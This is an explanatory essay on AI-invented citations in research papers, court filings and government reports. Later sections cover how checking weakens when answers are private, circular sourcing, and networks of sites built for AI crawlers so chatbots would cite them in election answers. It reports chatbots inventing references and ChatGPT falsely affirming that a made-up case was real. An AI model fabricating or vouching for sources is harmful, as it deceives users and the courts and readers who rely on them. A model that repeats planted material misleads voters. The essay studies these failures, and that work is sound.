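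Nine of the 13 were *chimeric references*, invented references assembled from parts of real ones. One survey, for example, cited a long paper called "ContrastiveMix" by Lin, Chen and Liu about understanding speech that mixes languages. ContrastiveMix did appear at the conference named in the reference, but it is a short paper by Do, Lee and Hwang about searching for documents across languages.

Naddaf and Quill report that Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, found a chimeric reference to his own work when Google Scholar notified him of a citation in a dental journal. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had never formally published, but the reference placed it in *Nature* and gave a DOI that didn't lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper said that the team had used ChatGPT to look for references and had reviewed and verified them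 all, and called this one a corrupted citation that had slipped in during drafting. The journal corrected the reference.

A chimeric reference can look genuine after simple checks. One survey in İlter's sample cited a paper called "Self-Refine" with its correct arXiv number, but with invented authors and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title. A reader who followed the number would have found a paper on the right subject. İlter's first automated pass classed eight of the 13 invented references as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. Comparing authors exposed only two of the nine chimeric references. In most of the other cases, the search no longer found the real paper because the title had been altered, so there were no authors to compare.

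Tools that catch more invented references also tend to flag more real ones. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of them invented or otherwise faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 faulty ones.

The false alarms matter more in ordinary papers, where invented references are rare. If an editor ran RefChecker on 10,000 references, 30 of them invented, then at the rates in this test it would catch 29 and also flag about 5,000 real ones. The rates could be much lower in practice, since the test used only three documents. GPTZero, a company that screened papers submitted to an AI conference, flagged about 9,000 of more than 700,000 citations, and people still had to check the flagged ones by hand.

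Sakai and colleagues found that the more references their software flagged in a paper, the more likely the paper was to contain an invented one. Manual checks confirmed an invented reference in only 5 percent of papers with one flag, 61 percent of those with four, and 100 percent of those with nine or more. But two-thirds of the affected papers had only one or two flags, so an editor who looked only at papers with several would miss most of them.

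### Thinly spread or concentrated?

Zhao and colleagues argue that most hallucinated references do not come from a few bad papers. On arXiv, the proportion of papers in which up to 10 percent of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the proportion in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. İlter reached the opposite conclusion, because 46 of the 50 papers he checked had no invented references and two papers contained 11 of the 13 invented references he found.

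The two findings are compatible. İlter's worst papers had seven invented references out of 336 and four out of 194, about 2 percent of each list. By the measure Zhao and colleagues used, both would count as lightly affected. That measure shows that few papers consist largely of invented references, but not that invented references are spread evenly across papers. It can't show that directly, because Zhao and colleagues don't know which unmatched references in a given paper are invented.

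The *Lancet* audit is more informative because it identified individual references. Of the 2,810 affected papers, 2,564 (91 percent) had one or two invented references and 246 had three or more. Since the 2,564 papers had at least one each, the other 246 had at most 1,482 of the 4,046 invented references the audit found, or 37 percent. Most were therefore in papers with only one or two. But in one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the researchers checked were invented.

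*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 100 invented references from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They appeared in 53 papers, 49 of which had one or two each. The other four had between four and 13 each, together at least a quarter of the total. The study suggests that most of these authors had used AI to polish or fill gaps in a reference list, while a few had relied on AI throughout.

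How invented references are spread across papers affects how far the figures measure authors' failure to check sources. If nearly all the invented references came from a few papers, fraud or extreme carelessness could explain them. One or two in a list of forty suggest an otherwise ordinary author who accepted some of an AI's suggestions without looking them up.

### What the figures show about checking

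The number of invented references is only a minimum estimate of how many references authors failed to check, because unchecked references can also be real. In an experiment that Naddaf and Quill describe, GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews, and nearly 20 percent of the references were invented. Suppose authors keep every reference that a model like that suggests, without checking any. If 0.27 percent of all published references are invented as a result, about 1.4 percent must be unchecked suggestions from the model, most of them real. If a better model invents only 2 percent of its references, the same 0.27 percent would mean that 13.5 percent of published references are unchecked suggestions. So if invented references become rarer as models improve, that won't show that authors have started checking.

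The figures also exclude quotation errors, which are still far more common than invented references and affect about a sixth of quotations in medical journals. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the "bigger and more important problem" is AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete but not wholly invented.

Inexperienced authors and small teams produce more of the invented references. In the arXiv data from Zhao and colleagues, last authors on papers with hallucinated references had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. Larger teams had lower rates, perhaps because more people might notice a mistake. Small teams may also rely more on AI because they have fewer people to share the work.

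Experienced, careful researchers can still miss invented references. Topaz told 林 (*AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, 2026) that he began his audit after he nearly published one himself. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing that such tools invent references, had checked them all. He still missed one that the chatbot had inserted, and a journal editor questioned it.

Researchers disagree about how much blame the authors deserve. Topaz told Retraction Watch that many of the papers with one or two invented references probably contained "honest mistakes" by people who hadn't verified what an AI tool gave them. One commenter there could not believe anyone would call this honest, and wanted every such paper rejected or retracted. Both assume that authors should check their references, so they still share the verification norm even though they disagree about the penalty.

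Invented references are weaker evidence that reviewers have become careless, because even before AI, reviewers weren't expected to look up every reference. Language technology papers have a median of 39 references, and Sakai and colleagues note that conferences often give reviewers several papers on unfamiliar subjects and may penalise them for being late. A specialist may notice that a colleague never wrote a cited paper, but other reviewers are unlikely to. Reviewers could once assume that almost every cited work existed, and AI has made that assumption less safe.

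The evidence on whether editors catch invented references is mixed. In PubMed Central, the most influential tenth of journals had markedly lower rates than the rest, but across the middle range a journal's influence made no consistent difference. At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers, though they may not have known about many of them. Grounded AI told *Nature* that its software flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published work. The company, which sells this software, interprets the difference as a sign that publishers catch a large share. Some of those submissions may have been rejected for other reasons, as on arXiv.

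At least some editors now check references more than they did before AI. Alison Johnston, a co-editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, told *Nature* that she runs submissions through plagiarism software to find references that only partly match published ones, then looks those up herself. She did not do this before 2025. In January 2026 she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions because of fake references.

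## Why do invented sources keep reaching courts and governments?

A court ought to be one of the hardest places to pass off an invented source. Reviewers of scientific papers rarely look up every reference, but lawyers have a professional duty to check the cases they cite. Opposing lawyers have a motive to expose false citations, and judges can punish the lawyers who submit them.

All of these safeguards were used in *Mata v. Avianca*, the case that made the problem famous. Roberto Mata sued an airline in New York, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee. In 2023 his lawyers filed a brief that relied on several court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions and told Judge P. Kevin Castel, who ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. Mata's lawyers then filed text that ChatGPT had written. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. *How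 to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his ruling that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

The lawyer who did the research thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine. He asked it whether one of the decisions was real, and it replied that it was. His colleague signed the brief without reading any of the decisions because the two had worked together for more than 25 years and he trusted the research.

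Castel attached one of the fake decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling as an example. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main databases American lawyers use to look up cases, then added the fake decision's full text, with links to other fake cases, according to UNC Law Library. Both companies removed the text within days. Only one other court has cited *Varghese* since, in a decision disciplining a lawyer.

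The programmer Simon Willison suspected at the time that the story would spread widely enough to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that assumption naive.

### Counting the cases

He was writing about a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had started that April. It listed about 712 court decisions in late 2025 and 979 in late January 2026. Vaquill, a legal software company, recorded 2,184 on the site as of 10 October, 1,492 of them from the United States. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the total was 2,334 by 23 November.

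Charlotin includes a decision in his database if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, mostly false citations. He leaves out allegations, apart from a few that he judges worth including. The database can't include false citations that nobody noticed, or that a judge noticed but never mentioned in writing.

The count can therefore rise for several reasons. Suppose lawyers use AI for 100 of every 1,000 filings, 5 percent of those contain an invented case, and courts catch and report 40 percent of the affected filings, which produces two decisions. Later, lawyers use AI for 400 of every 1,000 filings, 2 percent of those contain an invented case, and courts catch and report 75 percent of them, which produces six decisions. The count has tripled, although the error rate in AI-assisted filings has fallen by more than half and the number of affected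 filings has risen only from five to eight.

All three quantities probably changed. Hicks cites a survey of law students with summer jobs at law firms, in which the share who used AI at work rose from 80 to 96 percent in a year. Detection has improved too. Charlotin built a program that checks references, and it found at least two invented ones in a Kansas brief. The judge in that case had not established whether the brief contained any.

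The number of new decisions now seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline. He doesn't think there are many cases "all things considered", which is fair because US federal courts alone receive hundreds of thousands of new civil cases a year.

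Some of the fall may disappear as he finds more decisions. The figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. The database held only about 712 towards the end of 2025, so he must have added about 230 of those later. A similar backlog could account for the drop between the first and third quarters. The fourth quarter is harder to explain this way, because at its current pace it would end with only about 200 decisions. Judges may also have stopped remarking on invented cases because they no longer find them surprising. But with more lawyers using AI, a fall in the count is reasonable evidence that invented cases have become less common in AI-assisted filings.

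Canada's figures end too early to show whether the same thing happened there. *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) reports 211 invented cases in 111 decisions between January 2024 and 10 March 2026. Courts issued seven of those decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. In 29 of the 111, they did not establish whether AI was responsible. In 54, they mentioned invented cases without identifying them, so the true number is probably higher than 211. Macintosh Zheng, a former litigator, has a commercial interest in the problem because he is building a tool that checks legal citations, but anyone can look up the decisions he counted.

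In the United Kingdom, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a smaller list, which reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

### Who files them

Most of the people caught have no lawyer. They account for 78.4 percent of the Canadian decisions and, according to UNC Law Library, about 60 percent of the American ones. Many can't afford one. Macintosh Zheng points out that a confidently worded, well-formatted list of cases gives them no reason to suspect that the cases are invented. They may never have heard of *Mata*, and they usually can't access the databases lawyers use.

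In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or probably caused. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, half were solo practices and another 39.5 percent were firms of two to 25 lawyers. The lawyers represented plaintiffs in 56 percent of the cases and defendants in 31 percent. The software is known in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

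Small firms have fewer people to check a brief, but they also make up most of the American legal profession, so these figures don't show how much more likely a small firm is to make the mistake. Large firms appear in the data too, including two with more than 1,000 lawyers. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and courts faulted one of them four times within 30 days.

Public officials have made the same mistake. Charlotin's list includes a prosecutor in California and a judge in India whose decision cited four invented cases. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a post on the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution, quotes a *Guardian* report about a senior Crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary case to the High Court in England. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer shown during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may have found the case without opening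 a chatbot.

### Why penalties have not stopped it

A penalty deters people who know they are taking a risk, such as a writer who makes up a source on purpose. A lawyer who believes that ChatGPT has looked up a case doesn't know there is a risk. Pfefferkorn found that in many cases the lawyer hadn't understood that AI tools could produce inaccurate results.

Companies that sell legal software encouraged this belief. Some advertised their research tools as free of hallucinations. Westlaw's AI tools appeared in six of the 34 cases where Pfefferkorn could identify the software. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in legal research tools that retrieve documents. The study tested GPT-4-era products, so current rates may be much lower, but lawyers were using those products for their briefs when many of these cases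 arose.

Others relied on a colleague. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case, a lawyer used AI tools to write an outline and sent it to lawyers at another firm, K&L Gates, who put its citations into a brief without knowing where they came from. Nobody at either firm checked them. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. The retired judge handling the dispute found some of the cited decisions persuasive and discovered the problem when he tried to read them. He ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

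Two lawyers can check citations less reliably than one. Suppose a lawyer working alone checks the citations in 80 percent of briefs. When two lawyers share a brief, each may expect the other to check, and so each checks only 40 percent of the time. If they decide independently, 36 percent of briefs (0.6 × 0.6) go unchecked, compared with 20 percent for the lawyer working alone.

The most common explanation is lack of time. Pfefferkorn summarises an article by the news site 404 Media, which collected the explanations 18 lawyers gave after getting caught. They described heavy caseloads, illness, caring for relatives, and assistants or co-counsel whose work they had trusted. The lawyers were offering these excuses to judges deciding on a punishment, so some may be exaggerated. But Pfefferkorn finds the general picture plausible, and notes that lawyers were making mistakes under the same pressures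 long before AI. Lawyers who use AI because they lack time for research probably also lack time to check its output.

Courts also punish most offenders lightly. In the 50 most recent decisions on Charlotin's list in late January 2026, courts ordered someone to pay money in only four. He recorded two of the amounts, $500 and $7,000. In 29 of the 50, the court gave only a warning or imposed no penalty that he recorded. Penalties in the rest ranged from an order to amend a filing to dismissal of the claim. Thirty of the 50 decisions concerned people without lawyers, whom judges are reluctant to punish for an honest mistake.

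Some judges have concluded that small fines don't stop lawyers from citing fake cases. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to the state bar. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment were enough, she would not have had so many earlier examples to cite. Lawyers who have just been caught sometimes do it again. In June 2026 the blogger Mike Masnick described how lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, replaced a brief that cited fake cases with a corrected version that cited more. Many courts have since made filers certify that their citations are real.

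Penalties may still have led some lawyers to check more. Charlotin's list contains only the failures, and nobody has counted the lawyers who looked up their citations after reading about *Mata*.

### A football match that never took place

Government documents usually have no opposing lawyer to check the citations. In October 2025, Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group had to decide whether supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The group relied mainly on West Midlands Police, and on 16 October it advised Aston Villa to give visiting supporters no tickets.

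After public criticism, the group agreed to reconsider and asked the police for a written report. Its chair wanted information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". In the report, which the group discussed on 24 October, the police wrote that Maccabi's most recent match in the United Kingdom was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. The two teams had not played each other. The chief inspector of constabulary later found that some of the report's material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and that the officer in charge of intelligence had not helped prepare the report (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, letter to the home secretary).

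The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because it first appeared a week later. Other AI output may have played a part. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) shows that a police letter of 10 October also included some claims from an AI search, about disorder when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024. The letter said that "people were thrown into the river". Dutch police told Cooke that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had gone into a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

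The police also made mistakes without AI. They reported that 5,000 officers had been on duty in Amsterdam, while the Dutch put the number at 1,200. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called the higher figure a "professional assumption". Cooke concluded that the force had suffered from confirmation bias, meaning officers expected trouble from the visiting supporters and gave too much weight to anything that fitted that expectation.

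Several outsiders had to step in before this was put right. The *Sunday Times* obtained the report and asked the Dutch police about it, who disputed parts of it. On 1 December MPs on the committee asked Guildford about the West Ham match. Guildford accepted that it was wrong but blamed "social media scraping" and, The JC reported, stood by the document's "key tenets". On 6 January he told the MPs that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. Another member of the force then told Cooke's inspectors that it came from Microsoft's Copilot, and Guildford wrote to the committee to correct his evidence.

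The committee accepted that he had not deliberately misled it, because officers had used Copilot without authorisation and had not told him at first. It still criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". It also found that the advisory group had failed to challenge the police, though the events in Amsterdam were on public record.

The supporters missed the match, and the force damaged its relations with Birmingham's Jewish community, which it hadn't properly consulted. Harris (2026) reports in *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* that the affair also forced Guildford out. By then, Cooke's team had gone through about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people. Their investigation covered much more than one fixture, but an officer could have looked up that fixture in a minute.

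### A consultant's footnotes

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The review should have included its own checks, but Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report dated 4 July 2025* cited academic works that didn't exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

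Christopher Rudge, who studies welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors. Accounting Times reports that he counted more than a dozen invented items attributed to his colleagues. According to a press enquiry that DEWR later released, one was a book about the welfare agency Centrelink, supposedly by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. Rudge knew Crawford's work and had never heard of the book. Someone outside the field might have searched for the title, failed to find it and blamed the library catalogue.

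The *Australian Financial Review* published the story on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report. Deloitte then submitted a corrected version. BusinessNow.mt reported that this version disclosed the firm's use of a system based on GPT-4o, which the original had not mentioned. In its *Apology* (2025), a letter from its chief executive to the department, Deloitte took responsibility for not following "appropriate review and oversight processes".

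Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) reports that Deloitte refunded only the final instalment of its A$439,000 contract, although some headlines suggested a full refund. The department maintained that the corrections did not affect the review's recommendations. Even if that is right, officials had accepted and published a report whose references they could have checked with a few searches.

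The firm soon had a similar problem in Canada. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how a report for a provincial government on the shortage of nurses and doctors attributed several fake studies to real researchers.

### Citations for "body literacy"

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Recipients would have to teach "body literacy", which HHS described as understanding how a healthy body functions. The notices supported the idea with seven citations.

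Two local governments and two other organisations sued, and Kate Talmor, one of their lawyers, looked up all seven citations. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) describes her findings, which she reported in a sworn statement. Two of the articles did not exist. Three more were chimeric references, which combined real authors with journals that had never published the work and titles close to those of real articles. The articles that HHS might have meant didn't support its claims either. One was about infections among adults with several partners, but HHS's claim was about adolescents' sexual decisions. Talmor did not challenge the other two citations.

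In his ruling on 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper called such false citations "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but that is not a finding that anyone at HHS had used AI. Even without the false citations, the department would have struggled to show that teaching body literacy met the legal test. By law, three-quarters of the programme's money must go to repeating projects that rigorous studies have shown to work, and HHS itself had written that standards for teaching body literacy barely existed anywhere in the country.

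Ertelt (2026), writing for an anti-abortion news site, reports in *Judge Lets Trump Admin Defund Planned Parenthood’s Sex Ed Programs for Now* that Cooper's ruling barred HHS from applying the new criteria to future grants but left in place its earlier decision to stop funding Planned Parenthood's programmes.

### Who did the checking?

Court rules entitle an opponent to a copy of every filing and time to answer it. Talmor had the same advantages once her clients sued HHS, and the judge ruled just over five weeks after they filed. Finding the Australian and British errors took more luck. Rudge happened to know the people whose work Deloitte had invented, and the police report reached journalists because somebody leaked it.

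Publication helped too. South Africa published a draft national policy on AI for public comment on 10 April 2026, and about two weeks later the news site News24 revealed that some of the academic journals it cited did not exist. Later that month, the communications minister announced that he was withdrawing the draft. ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that the withdrawal became official in June.

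In all these government cases, people inside the institution had the first chance to check, and they could have caught the simplest errors with a search engine. But they had less reason to look than outsiders did. A consultant wants to deliver the report, an official wants to publish it, and a police officer may already believe what it says. The person who finds the error tends to be a rival, a journalist or a specialist who recognises a colleague's name. The same errors could remain for years in an internal briefing that none of these outsiders sees.

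## What does weaker checking do to public discussion?

An answer in a private chat has an even smaller audience than an internal briefing. Only the person who asked sees it, so if that person doesn't check it, nobody else can.

If 200 people read the same newspaper article about road deaths and each has a 1 percent chance of checking the figure, the chance that at least one of them checks it is about 87 percent (1 − 0.99^200). If the figure is in an AI answer that only one person reads, the chance is 1 percent.

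Two hundred people with private answers would make as many checks as the newspaper's readers, two on average. But a reader who finds a mistake in the article can tell the other 199, who all read the same sentence. Someone who finds a mistake in a private answer doesn't know who else received it. Suppose the figure is wrong and any newspaper reader who discovers this alerts all the others. Either everyone learns of the error or nobody does, and on average 27 of the 200 remain misled. If a chatbot gives the same wrong figure to 200 people separately, an average of 198 remain misled.

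This assumes that readers decide independently whether to check, that all are equally likely to do so, that a check always exposes the error, and that the correction reaches everyone. But most corrections reach few people. If this one reached a quarter of the readers, about 157 would remain misled. Readers may also check less because they expect someone else to. If that cut each reader's chance of checking to 0.1 percent, the chance that anybody checked would fall to 18 percent, still far more than 1 percent.

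A person who publishes an AI answer regains some of these readers. Anyone in the speed-limit thread can check a pasted answer, and anyone on X can check a reply from Grok. But in the data from Bobek and colleagues, the median Grok reply had only 44 views. Even if every view came from a different person with a 1 percent chance of checking, the chance that anyone checked the reply would be 36 percent.

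The best evidence that questions have moved out of public view comes from programming. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024) studied Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions and vote on the answers. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there had fallen by about 25 percent relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Experienced users reduced their posting about as much as beginners did. But programmers can often test an answer by running the code, so losing other people's scrutiny probably matters less there than for a claim about road deaths.

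In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) worries that propagandists can use AI to deceive people out of public view by writing a different message for each small group. A rebuttal may then never reach the people who saw the claim. The paper argues that this could happen but doesn't test it.

The calculation also ignores that companies can correct an answer for everyone at once. After NPR showed Microsoft which searches had produced bad AI summaries in its propaganda test, those searches stopped producing summaries. Few newspaper corrections take effect so quickly. But someone had to find the errors first, and people who had already read the summaries presumably never heard about the change.

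### Circular sourcing

In July 2008, 17-year-old Dylan Breves edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say it was also known as a "Brazilian aardvark". He had made up the name after he and his brother saw some coatis on holiday and mistook them for aardvarks. The *Independent*, the *Daily Mail* and a University of Chicago Press book later used the name, as Eric Randall recounted in the *New Yorker* in 2014. Wikipedia's article eventually cited a 2010 *Telegraph* story as evidence for it.

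This is *circular sourcing*, in which a text seems to be confirmed by a source that took the claim, directly or indirectly, from that same text. Ordinary checking doesn't expose it. A reader who followed Wikipedia's footnote would have found a real newspaper article that contained the name. To discover the problem, the reader would have had to search for uses of the name from before Breves's edit and find none.

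AI makes it cheaper to produce sources that look independent. *Michigan's newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others' reporting* (Howard, 2026) describes Prism News, a network of sites that uses AI to rewrite local reporters' work. If a chatbot cited both an original story and the rewritten version, a reader might think two newsrooms had established the same fact, even though the rewrite would repeat the original reporter's mistakes.

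A chatbot can also attribute a false claim to a respectable source. In NPR's test, Meta AI was asked about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It replied that the claim came from a report in the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report, but pro-Russian sites had spread a video made to look like the magazine's own. Meta AI did say, six paragraphs into its answer, that it could find no official confirmation.

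Before the November 2026 US midterms, somebody created sources that chatbots could easily find and read. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes how NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, credited him with the most detailed published plan, and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. The *Beacon* describes itself as a local news site, but all 16 of its stories were about McCann.

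It was one of 37 sites identified by the security firm VisionHeight, most of them promoting Democrats. All 37 were registered on September 15, 36 of them within eight minutes. The sites were open to AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for chatbots, and many of their articles were arranged as questions and answers. Ten posed as local news outlets, each promoting one candidate for the House of Representatives. For each of those candidates, a second site published favourable opinion articles. A voter who found both sites could easily have taken them for two independent sources. NPR couldn't establish who ran the sites, and the Democrats' House campaign committee denied any involvement.

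NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's search engine. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, and Gemini never did. NPR asked each question only once. It was also looking for these sites, so the share would presumably be much lower for election questions in general. The articles weren't necessarily false, and most of the sites were openly partisan and linked to sources such as voting records. But a voter who got the answer about McCann would have needed to know that the "local newspaper" existed to promote the candidate ChatGPT had just put first.

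Political groups were already running sites that mimic local news before chatbots. Axios' *National Democrats mimic news sites to influence voters in Colorado* (2022) counted at least 51 such sites in a Democratic network. According to the Tow Center's *“Pink Slime” Partisan journalism and the future of local news*, the vast majority of partisan local sites belonged to the Metric Media network, which had more than 1,100 sites and was tied to conservative and pro-business groups. Such sites used to need advertising or social media to find readers. ChatGPT can now show them to people who have never heard of them and only asked a neutral question.

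Gemini's results suggest that companies can keep these sites out of their answers. Google had taken action against a site in the network after at least one ranked above the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia on its first page of results in early October. OpenAI told NPR that it acts on problems brought to its attention. NPR then repeated one of its questions five times, and ChatGPT cited the *Beacon* every time.

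In Armenia, a false story seemed to persist after it was debunked. In March 2026, fake videos showed two rock stars, Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth, criticising the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. Fact-checkers at the news outlet CivilNet exposed the videos as fake. For *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026) later asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude whether internationally renowned artists had criticised Pashinyan. They asked each chatbot twice in each of three languages, and 11 of the 24 answers were a confident yes.

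The fake videos may not have caused those answers. In the answers CivilNet quotes, the chatbots named other artists, including the singer Serj Tankian, not the two in the videos. CivilNet found no record of the criticism, so the chatbots may have invented it, since it is unsurprising for a musician to criticise a politician. The question was also broad enough that a yes could be right for reasons the fact-checkers hadn't found. On six other false stories about Armenia, neutral questions produced only one wrong answer out of about 144.

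Researchers disagree about how much planted material affects chatbots. Hovhannisyan and colleagues cite an estimate that the pro-Russian Pravda network publishes more than three million articles a year. They also cite leaked documents in which a Russian agency planned to influence language models in this way. But *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a 2025 study by Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, found that only 5 percent of chatbot answers repeated Kremlin disinformation and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked sites. The researchers concluded that chatbots mostly cited these sites when reliable sources had written little on the subject. In NPR's test, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them.

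Both explanations would account for the *Beacon*, since it is easy to plant a source in a local race that few reporters cover. A chatbot may do well on a famous Russian falsehood, which fact-checkers have already written about, but badly on a candidate's record. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36 percent of chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

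Chatbots can also expose circular sourcing and trace claims further than most people would themselves. When NPR's testers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not audited data. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots had found him debunkings that existed only in Turkish.

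### Late requests for evidence

In a public thread, someone may ask for a source only after most readers have left. In *When Visibility Outpaces Verification*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) looked for this in two Reddit forums about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users. They collected 865 threads from January 1 to February 6, 2026, and recorded when a comment first contained an evidence cue, such as a request for a source, a web address, or a phrase like "according to".

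People on r/moltbook mostly speculated about what agents could do. In threads in the top quarter by score, the first verification cue took a median of 4.2 hours to appear, if it appeared at all, compared with about 20 minutes in other threads. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that when a post looks popular, people assume others have already verified it.

The popular threads were actually about twice as likely to get a cue at all. The medians leave out every thread that never got one, which was most of them. Counting all r/moltbook threads gives a different picture:

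| Time since the post | Top-scoring threads with a cue | Other threads with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9% | 12% |
| 6 hours | 19% | 14% |
| 24 hours | 27% | 15% |
| End of the study | 33% | 16% |

The popular threads were slightly behind after an hour and ahead by the sixth. They probably also attracted comments for longer. If a thread gets two comments in twenty minutes and no more, any cue must come within those twenty minutes, while a thread that stays active all day may get its first cue in the evening. The medians would then differ even if every comment were equally likely to ask for evidence.

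The threshold for "popular" was also low. A score of 6 put a thread in the top quarter on r/moltbook, and a score of 3 was enough on r/openclaw, a more technical forum. Shi and DiFranzo recorded the scores at the end of the period, so they don't know how popular a thread looked when its first readers decided whether to ask for a source.

The keyword measure has problems too. It doesn't distinguish supplying a link from asking for one, and it would match a comment about "open source" software. On r/openclaw, the median wait was 0.00 hours, which means at least half of the threads with a cue got it within about 18 seconds. Few people could read a post and question it that quickly, so many of those cues were probably automatic messages or links that people added to their own posts.

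So the study gives little support to the idea that popularity discourages people from asking for evidence, and Shi and DiFranzo make no causal claim. The table does show that two-thirds of the most popular r/moltbook threads never got a cue. In the rest, many people may have read the post before the cue appeared, but the data don't include how many.

To explain why delay matters, Shi and DiFranzo miscite a 2021 experiment by Nadia Brashier and colleagues as evidence that later corrections can be less effective. The experiment found the reverse. Participants saw a "true" or "false" label before, during or after reading each headline. A week later, labels shown afterwards had reduced mistakes by 25.3 percent, compared with 8.6 percent for labels shown during reading and 5.7 percent for those shown before. But participants saw the later labels only moments after the headlines, while they were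 still taking part. When a correction arrives after four hours, many of the people who need it won't see it at all.

### Dismissing true evidence

People who can't tell which claims to trust may stop trusting any of them. *The Verification Crisis* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) surveyed 21 experts on AI and disinformation, one of whom feared that people would "stop believing in the possibility of truth altogether". This is a fear from a very small sample of specialists, not evidence of how the public behaves. Ferrara also expects societies to drift towards believing either convincing fakes or nothing.

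Believing nothing can do more damage than it seems, because most news is true. For example, someone who sees 95 true stories and 5 false ones, and believes 60 percent of the true ones and 30 percent of the false, would make 39.5 mistakes on average. Of these, 38 would come from doubting true stories. If distrust lowered both rates by 10 points, they would believe 9.5 fewer true stories and 0.5 fewer false ones. Alberto Acerbi, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued on similar grounds in 2022 that more effort should go into raising trust in reliable news than into fighting falsehoods.

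In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick tested whether being unsure about a fake video lowers people's trust in news. They showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. More people were unsure about the video than were deceived by it, and those who were unsure reported less trust in news on social media. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to be unsure, and people who already distrusted the news may have been quicker to doubt the video.

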